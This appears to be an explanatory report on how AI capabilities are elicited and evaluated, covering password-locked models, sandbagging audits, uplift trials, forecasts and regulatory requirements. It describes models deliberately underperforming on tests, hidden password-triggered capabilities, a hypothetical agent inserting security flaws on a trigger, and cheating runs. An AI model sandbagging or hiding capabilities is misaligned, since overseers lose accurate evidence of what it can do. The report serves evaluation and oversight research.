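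| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times as high |
| Having a second program choose the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times as high |

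Most of the techniques had a gain above 5. For the first row, Davidson and colleagues compared Toolformer, a small model that uses tools, to GPT-3, which had used about twenty times as much training compute. Toolformer did better, so the gain was at least 20. They relied on published results rather than running their own experiments, so they have little confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also often narrow. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions had a gain of over 3,900 on instruction-following, but made no difference on many other language benchmarks.

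Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, which means introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Their figures are less useful for deciding how large the buffer should be today. Many models now reason step by step without being asked, so asking them to do so adds less than it once did, but nobody can rule out a new technique with as large an effect as that one had.

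### Testing the evaluators' methods

With an ordinary model, evaluators don't know how much capability they have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained models with hidden capabilities they could measure. A password-locked model imitates a strong model when the prompt contains a password, and a much weaker one when it doesn't. The researchers tried to restore the model's strong performance without the password, and could compare the result with its score with the password.

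They tested four main tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs, and answering the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but often did far worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of evaluations like Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

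If evaluators have no good demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning. In one method, the researchers repeatedly generated 640 answers and trained the model on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming but was less successful in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced good solutions to learn from. When a locked model produced random tokens, reinforcement learning couldn't improve it.

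These capabilities may have been easy to restore because the researchers had hidden them only at the end of training. To check, they trained small models on a toy task and locked some of them from the start. Those models could still be unlocked, but doing so took two to four times as much data.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning, prompting and steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Prompting restored hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, but steering didn't. On a programming task, only fine-tuning restored performance in the model where it had been hidden by the most resistant method.

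Later work has tried more precise changes inside the network. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes how researchers revealed hidden capabilities by finding and intervening on particular attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. The interventions have little effect on the accuracy of honest answers. But the method still needs questions for supervision and tuning, for which the researchers set aside 400 from MMLU.

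### Models that underperform on purpose

Failure is even weaker evidence if a model may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect this. A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, did worse on some benchmarks unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but some had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team then had to identify the sandbaggers.

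At first, the blue team could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but couldn't train them. After 160 person-hours, it had classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labeled all three benign models as sandbaggers.

Much of the blue team's error came from prompting. The team expected a good prompt to help a sandbagger more than a benign model, but benign models sometimes improved just as much, even with unrelated prompts. Cedar, which the red team had trained to imitate a weaker model, improved less than two of the benign models. Another model, Yew, was a weak model padded with layers that did nothing, and it failed because it couldn't do the tasks. The blue team was suspicious of it too, because they expected it to do better.

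The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned each model for many passes on a single transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a task from the benchmark. This fully restored Cedar's performance, and the team identified it correctly. Training would have exposed Oak too, but Oak underperformed only on a set of computer-security puzzles that required tools, and the team ran out of time to set up training for those. In the end, the team classified two of the five models correctly.

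Oak also shows why a result on one task may not apply to another. Cedar underperformed broadly, and training it on one benchmark usually improved its scores on others, but training Oak on other benchmarks did not improve its score on the puzzles. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help with either sandbagger, although Hofstätter and colleagues, among others, had reported success with similar training.

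Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons. A model that recognised that it was being trained might do well on the training examples but still underperform elsewhere. It might also avoid good answers so consistently that reinforcement learning had none to reward.

### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or create one?

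A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't always mean that the model already had the ability. In the auditing game, Baobab, a benign model, gained 10 points on a set of science questions after training on one demonstration. Oak, which was locked with a password, gained about 35 points on its puzzles after training, but entering the password added only 13. Removing the lock explains those 13 points, and the other 22 or so must come from ordinary elicitation or learning.

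The amount of training is a poor guide to whether it revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. Most of the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues surveyed used less than 1 percent of the original training compute, but it taught models to use unfamiliar tools. In the auditing game, a single demonstration raised most models' scores at noughts and crosses to nearly 100 percent. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the demonstrated moves.

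Evaluators can learn more by comparing the information supplied in training with what the model can do afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues used up to 512 demonstrations for MMLU. At two bits per answer, these supplied at most 1,024 bits, but an answer key for the roughly 3,000 questions they held back for validation would need about 6,000. The training answers can't have supplied that key, so the model must have had much of the knowledge already. This argument works better for facts than for methods, because a short demonstration can teach a rule that solves any number of new problems.

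Poor demonstrations can also help separate the two explanations. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on the weak model's answers, performance rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers could hardly have taught the models to do better, so the training probably disturbed the lock. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives related evidence from ordinary models. Its method can match or exceed training with human supervision on a variety of tasks, and the improvement can't have come from human labels because the method uses none.

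*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making behaviour that was already within the model's reach more reliable. Evaluators can't tell from the training method whether this has happened. Supervised fine-tuning, for instance, may use solutions that a stronger model produced and the original model could never have found.

Evaluators can apply the definition by sampling the original model many times. If it solves a problem on average once in 1,000 attempts, a run of 1,000 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of including a success. Later training that raises this rate has made an existing behaviour more reliable. But if the original rate was one in a billion, the run will almost certainly include no successes. Someone therefore has to decide how rare a behaviour can be and still count as within reach.

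Whether it matters that fine-tuning created a skill or only revealed it depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to know what a network learned in its original training needs to exclude anything the fine-tuning added. Harding and Sharadin count a model with changed weights as a new model anyway. If a developer is about to publish the weights, though, users will be able to fine-tune the model themselves, so a dangerous skill that appears after one demonstration is about equally worrying whether the demonstration created it or revealed it.

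### What people can extract and what the model may do

Evaluators can use elicitation to set an upper limit on two things. One is what people could get out of the model through prompts, a harness or fine-tuning. The testers stand in for those people, so the limit holds only if the testers are at least as capable.

The other is what the model might do by itself when inputs in deployment differ from those in the test. Suppose a company lets only trusted staff use a coding agent, and the agent behaves well in every test but inserts security flaws whenever a file mentions a certain client. The staff aren't trying to misuse the agent, so a limit on what they could extract from it doesn't address this risk. The company needs to know how much damage the agent could do if some input set off the behaviour.

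Testers can't try every input, so they may never find the one that reveals a harmful capability. They can instead train a copy of the model to perform the harmful task as well as possible, and use the copy's score to estimate the worst the original might do. Similarly, single-demonstration training in the auditing game showed what Cedar could do without the blue team having to guess the password.

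### When is a claim of inability justified?

A claim that a model can't do something is easiest to support when it covers few contexts. Evaluators can support "The model can't solve these problems with this prompt and 50,000 tokens" just by running enough attempts on representative problems. "The model can't solve these problems" is harder to support because it also covers prompts and harnesses that don't exist yet. Most useful claims fall between these two. For example, an evaluator might claim that with a command line, up to 10 million tokens, and fine-tuning on up to 500 demonstrations, the model solves fewer than 5 percent of these problems.

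To support the invented claim, evaluators would have to try seriously to disprove it. They would improve the set-up on development problems and measure the result on new ones. METR's protocol also requires a confidence interval that lies entirely below the threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, the evaluators either run all the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold. Each new round makes it more likely that they will get a low result by chance, so they also have to correct for when they stop.

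Evaluators also have to keep the model from refusing. The checklist *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends giving outside evaluators a "helpful-only" version of the model, one not trained to refuse, and switching off any safeguards that operate while it runs.

Evaluators also need evidence that their methods would have found the capability if it had been there. They could lock a similar capability behind a password in a copy of the model and ask a team that doesn't know the password to recover it. If the team fails, its failure to find the capability in the original model is little evidence that the capability is absent. Success supports the team's methods but isn't conclusive, since a natural obstacle may be harder to remove than a password lock.

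Sometimes an argument can establish a limit on what a model can do in any context, including those nobody has tried. If a model has no information about a random four-digit code, for example, no prompt can make its first guess better than chance. This kind of argument works for few capabilities that matter for safety, because those capabilities depend on skill as well as information.

Fine-tuning gives the best evidence when evaluators have good demonstrations, but for some tasks nobody can write them. If a model might be better than any person at finding weaknesses in software, demonstrations by human experts may not bring out everything it can do. Reinforcement learning may help if the model sometimes succeeds and evaluators can recognise when it does. When evaluators can use neither method, a claim that a model can't do something rests mostly on prompting, which failed to expose Cedar.

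## Whose tools, knowledge and budget should an evaluation assume?

An evaluator who reports that a model can't do something has to state which prompts, tools and budgets the claim covers. The right range depends on the decision the evaluation will inform. The developer and the official who disagreed earlier needed answers to different questions, since one was thinking of a chat window and the other of an expensive harness.

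People mostly test models to compare them, predict how a product will perform, judge the risk of misuse, or forecast what later models will do. Each purpose calls for keeping some parts of the accessible context the same and searching for the best version of the others.

| Purpose | What stays fixed | What evaluators search over |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing models | Tasks, scoring, documents, permitted tools and overall budget | Either nothing, or the prompt and harness separately for each model |
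| Predicting performance in a product | The product's harness, tools, documents, safeguards and spending limit | Only the settings that the company could still change |
| Judging misuse | The misuser's skill, knowledge, money and time | Anything such a person could try, including ways round the safeguards |
| Forecasting | Tasks, scoring and method of measurement | Prompts, harnesses and budgets that may become ordinary later |

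### Comparing models

When two models attempt the same tasks in the same harness, any difference between their scores comes from the models, from how well each one suits the harness, or from chance. Using a common harness also requires fewer benchmark runs. Testing six models in one harness takes six runs, while trying every combination of five harnesses and four prompts for each model takes 120.

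A common harness also gives evaluators fewer chances to tailor the set-up to the test. If a model succeeds half the time on each of 100 tasks, whichever of ten harnesses it uses, its score in any one harness will typically be within about five points of 50 percent. But the best of the ten scores will average nearly 58 percent, so an evaluator who publishes only that score will overstate the model's success rate by almost eight points on average. To avoid this, evaluators can choose the harness using one set of tasks and measure the score on another.

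The argument for testing each model with its best harness is that a shared harness may suit some models better than others. Harding and Sharadin object to shared prompts for this reason, and in Starace's GAIA tests the choice of harness could change which of two models scored higher.

Giving every model the same token limit can put some at a disadvantage. In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, through an interface that couldn't return several candidate replies to one request. The harness therefore used more tokens per action, and METR raised the limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had used. With the old limit, the model might have run out of tokens because of the interface.

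A model may perform better in another harness than in its own developer's. METR also tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's Codex harness and estimated a 50% time horizon of less than an hour, compared with about 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's general-purpose harness. The two sets of tasks weren't identical, so the comparison is rough. An evaluator who wants a model's best harness has to search for it and can report only the best one found.

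Reporting both kinds of score answers more questions than either does alone. Here are made-up results for two models:

| Model | Common harness | Best harness found |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 64% |
| B | 50% | 71% |

A company that wants to put a new model into existing software resembling the common harness should prefer A, while one willing to rebuild its software around the model has reason to prefer B. The scores in the last column are comparable only if the evaluator searched about equally hard for good harnesses and prompts for both models. If a developer spends three months on its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's, the comparison partly measures the difference in effort. The evaluator should therefore report how many harnesses and prompts it tried for each model and how many hours it spent on each model.

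### Predicting how a product will perform

The made-up support assistant from earlier answers customers from an index of company documents. To predict how well it will do, the company should test it with the index and safeguards that customers will encounter and the token limit the company is willing to pay for. A safeguard that wrongly blocks a question about a warranty counts as a failure, because the customer gets no answer.

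If the company is still choosing between two system prompts, it can try both on past questions, keep the better one and measure its success on new questions. Searching beyond those two prompts would produce a score that doesn't reflect the product customers will use. The test questions also have to resemble real ones. Customers misspell product names and leave out details, so a test written by the company's engineers could be too easy.

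Benchmarks can be misleading even when they use the right harness. METR observes that agents generally do better on software benchmarks than in messier real settings. Earlier agents could solve many difficult coding tasks that take a person an hour, yet they made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR therefore treats its benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds on what agents can do in the real world. That judgement is based on experience with agents up to November 2025 and may not hold for every later one.

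A benchmark score can be lower than the model would get with a better harness and still overstate how well the same agent would do at work.

### Matching the test to the misuser

For misuse, the relevant harness is the one an attacker could build. The UK's AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's capabilities to different kinds of malicious actor. It considers three ways in which these actors differ:

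- their technical skill in applying elicitation techniques
- their knowledge of the field, which they need to write good prompts and to assess the answers
- their access to the compute that complex methods require, such as running many agents together.

An actor may be strong in one respect and weak in another. A good programmer with no training in chemistry could build an excellent harness but fail to notice a wrong answer, while a chemist might notice the error but not know how to improve the prompt.

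The institute doesn't publish a fixed list of actors with its protocol. The following examples are invented:

| Actor | Skill with models | Knowledge of the field | Money and time | What testers should try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone beginner | Ordinary chat | Can't recognise most errors | A subscription and a few weeks | Plain requests and prompts that others have published |
| Criminal group | Can write a harness | Some practical experience | Thousands of dollars and several months | A custom harness and many attempts |
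| Well-funded organisation | Can fine-tune a model if it has access to the weights | Employs experts | Millions of dollars | Fine-tuning, many agents and expert selection of answers |

A sensible first test assumes the strongest actor's resources. If a serious attempt with those resources fails, weaker actors will probably fail too. If it succeeds, testers need to reduce the resources step by step to find out how many people could do the same. A capability that requires an expert team and a million dollars calls for different safeguards from one that requires only a subscription.

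The actors' resources also change over time. If someone publishes an effective harness, a beginner who couldn't write one can download it. Testers should therefore assume that even the weakest actor can use whatever is freely available on the day of the test.

### What a person can do with a model

The claims "the model can do X" and "this person can do X with the model" do not imply each other. A model may correctly answer an expert's question that a beginner might never think to ask. A person may also be able to carry out an experiment with advice from a model that cannot do the physical work itself.

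Researchers assess the second claim by measuring uplift, or how much more often people succeed with the model than without it. If 30 percent succeed with the model and 20 percent without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a risk ratio of 1.5.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the most demanding ones. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts who had worked without them on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores.

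Yet the models alone often did better than the people using them. The participants weren't getting the models' best performance, so testing the models alone would have overestimated what these users could do with them. Some participants had experience writing prompts or evaluating models, so they weren't all typical beginners. Only ten people completed the written and multiple-choice tasks, and each worked on some problems with models and others without.

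The difference was much smaller in physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks working without human guidance on five tasks that together represent how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet, with language models blocked. Everyone received four hours of training in using models before the researchers divided them into groups.

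The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five people without them (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The models may still have helped with parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days earlier, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four of the tasks.

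Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95 percent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI models could plausibly make people somewhat less successful or more than double their success rate.

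The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect on the core sequence. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them, far above the rates they observed. Even if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about 36 percent of the time.

Participants had difficulty partly because the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Of the participants who had models, 40 percent never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more weren't more successful in the cell task, so heavier use alone might not have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does.

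These results apply to models available between June and August 2025. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. A later model might give more accurate instructions or come with tools made for laboratory work, and users might have more practice with it. The trial didn't measure those effects, so its upper limit of 2.62 doesn't apply to 2026 models.

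For this study, the providers had switched off their safety classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful content, so these didn't cause the low success rate. But the participants were beginners rather than the most dangerous users, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. An expert might benefit more than a beginner because they can spot mistakes, or less because they already know the answers.

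### Forecasting

The AI Security Institute suggests that elicitation experiments could help forecasters predict what people will be able to do with future models, because what a specialist can get from a model today may indicate where capabilities are heading. For example, if a harness that takes a month to build doubles a score now, a later model might reach the doubled score in an ordinary chat window. The institute presents this as a promising idea but doesn't report how often such forecasts have been right.

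Another method is to extend a trend. After testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated how long OpenAI's 50% time horizon might become over the following six months:

1. It resampled its data many times to obtain a range of plausible growth rates and starting points.
2. It extended each trend as if OpenAI had already had the model for 60 days, since a developer may use a model internally before release.
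3. For each future date, it took the value that only 2.5 percent of the extrapolations exceeded.

This gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, a horizon it considered too short for agents to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive independently of people. It warned that an exceptional breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute could break the trend.

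Such a forecast can be difficult to check later. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was below the earlier worst case if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, and far above it if METR discarded those runs.

A forecaster also has to decide whether to update the harness as models change. With a fixed harness, the trend reflects the models more closely, although an old harness may suit new models badly. If evaluators keep improving the harness, the trend shows how fast models and harnesses are advancing together, which is closer to what users will experience. The forecaster should then report every change.

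### Relying on a developer's word

METR also needed to know whether a better way of using the model already existed, but it could test only tools it knew about. In its own tests, using more than 5 million tokens per attempt brought only modest gains, and neither Codex nor a simple harness with compaction seemed to do better than METR's own harness.

METR therefore asked OpenAI. According to METR's summary, OpenAI said that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR did not independently verify these statements and assumed for the evaluation that they were true.

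If OpenAI had withheld a harness that doubled the model's time horizon, METR's estimate would have been too low, and METR could not have discovered this from its own test logs. This is a weakness in the evidence, though it doesn't suggest that OpenAI's statements were false. METR published a summary of those statements, so readers could see which conclusions depended on them.

METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing, as it did for its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

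### What rules and guidance require

The most specific public requirements on elicitation come from the EU. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) and includes a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. The Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, whose obligations are mandatory.

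Developers who sign the July 2025 text commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art and that reduces the risk of missing capabilities or of being deceived by a model that sandbags. At a minimum, their elicitation has to match two things:

- what misusers could achieve in the risk scenario under consideration
- the model's expected use, including equivalent harnesses and tools.

These correspond to two of the four purposes, judging misuse and predicting performance in a product. The code covers the products that a developer plans for its own model, and also known uses of similar models unless the developer can rule out a similar use. So if a developer knows that other companies run similar models as agents, it can't justify testing its own model only in a chat window by saying it hasn't built an agent.

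The code leaves much to developers' judgement, because the misuser they have to match depends on the scenario. Its glossary more precisely describes hackers who threaten a developer's own security. One category has roughly the ability of ten experienced professionals, with several months to work and a budget of up to €1 million. Evaluators could describe misusers in the same way, so that readers could judge whether a test had used enough money and skill.

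Under the code, evaluators should also have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough compute for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix bugs and refusals that lower scores. The European Commission's text gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks, during which OpenAI reported a possible bug and recommended rerunning the evaluations.

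Under the code, a model may also qualify for lighter requirements if it is at least as safe as an earlier model that has already passed a full assessment. One condition is that its scores on suitable benchmarks are no higher, within a negligible margin of error. Another is that no known differences, such as in capabilities or tool access, could materially increase the risk. So a low score in a shared harness wouldn't be enough if the new model came with more powerful tools.

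*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the current version of OpenAI's own rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, on 15 April 2025. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI as saying it treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. OpenAI planned to combine cheap automated tests with less frequent but more rigorous deep dives. The *Preparedness Framework* also sets aside research categories in which the company is still developing elicitation techniques. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices relate to the EU code and California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the rules may soon change.

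The developers' test reports show what they did in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares reports on eight companies' models with the EU requirements. Only three of the companies mentioned elicitation:

| Developer and model | Attempts and budget | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests; five attempts at long virology tasks | Prompts revised after studying failures, tools, summaries of long sessions, versions not trained to refuse |
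| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts in some cybersecurity tests | Tools, harnesses, prompts and versions not trained to refuse |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests; 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 of two hours in machine-learning research | Tools, harnesses that make the model reflect on its work, and prompts over several turns |

Google DeepMind's two research budgets both total about 32 hours, so they differ mainly in how they divide the time. OpenAI reported using tools in its cybersecurity tests, but it didn't specify which tests had used harnesses, special prompts or versions not trained to refuse. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of elicitation for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The table covers models from 2025 and shows what the companies reported. They may have done more than that, and their own frameworks may require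 something different.

Guidance from the UK and US governments is less binding. The AI Security Institute's protocol is a checklist of good practice for its own teams, and the institute encourages other evaluators to include elicitation in their work. It advises them to establish a baseline, run a pilot study and share both negative and positive results, so that other teams don't repeat failed experiments. In the US, NIST's draft guide to benchmark evaluations sets out practices for testers, not a legal standard for elicitation.

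### How often do papers disclose the context?

Readers can match a result to their own purpose only if they know how the researchers obtained it. In *Frontier Lag*, first published in May 2026 and revised in September, Gringras and Salahshoor measured how often academic papers provide this information. They searched a publication database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates, of which 18,574 evaluated named language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law or programming. A language model extracted the details from each paper's title and abstract, and also from the full text when it was available, which was the case for 4,766 papers.

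Of the full texts, 71.9 percent described the prompting strategy, but only 18.4 percent gave the date of the evaluation. Among papers on models that could use tools, just 5.6 percent disclosed whether the model had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2 percent, disclosed every setting that applied to their model. That share rose from 0.6 percent for papers published in 2023 to 3 percent for those in 2026.

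Gringras and Salahshoor compared models using the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and gives GPT-5 a value of 150. Their main result is that the best model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best publicly available model at the time of the evaluation. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is roughly 8 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same index. The median paper's shortfall grew by about four points a year.

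The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't date their evaluations. For those papers, the researchers generally assumed the evaluation took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.83. For the 746 papers with a stated date and enough information to calculate a score, the median was 3.52 points. The assumed dates may therefore exaggerate the gap, or researchers who record the date may tend to use newer models.

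The sample is also limited, because the search probably found only about 60 percent of the relevant papers in the fields where the researchers checked its coverage. A hospital that still uses an old model may need an evaluation of it, so testing one isn't necessarily a mistake. The problem arises when someone reads the result as a statement about current AI. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for authors and recommend that journals enforce it and funders require it.

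### A completed capability statement

A capability statement needs enough detail for another evaluator to repeat the test and for readers to compare its context with their own. The example below is for the earlier accounts test, and both are invented. The test has one question about each of 200 small companies.

| Part of the statement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Calculate the percentage growth in a small company's operating profit from 2023 to 2024 |
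| Model version | Model M, release of 1 September 2026, with high reasoning effort and the provider's default temperature |
| Harness | Version 1.4 of a simple loop in which the model makes a tool call, reads the result and continues, without compaction |
| Tools | Spreadsheet queries and a calculator, with no web access |
| Documents | The company's accounts for both years, in a spreadsheet |
| Prompt rule | One prompt for every question, chosen from 12 candidates on 50 other companies, with no hints for individual questions |
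| Budget | 50,000 tokens and five minutes per question |
| Attempts | One per question, with no feedback |
| Success rule | An answer within 0.1 percentage points of an accountant's figure; refusals and timeouts count as failures |
| Reliability | 184 correct answers out of 200, or 92 percent (95 percent interval 87 to 95) |
| Date | 14 September 2026 |
| Unverified | The provider's statement that it didn't change the model during the test |

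The statement is most useful to a firm that keeps similar accounts in spreadsheets and would use the same model and harness. A firm with scanned paper accounts would need another test, because reading the scans could introduce errors. To compare Model M with a competitor, an evaluator could repeat the test changing only the model, then search for the competitor's best prompt and harness on the 50 development companies.

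If a person operates the model, the statement must also describe that person. For the trial by Hong and colleagues, it would describe adults who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods, received four hours of training in using language models, and had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.
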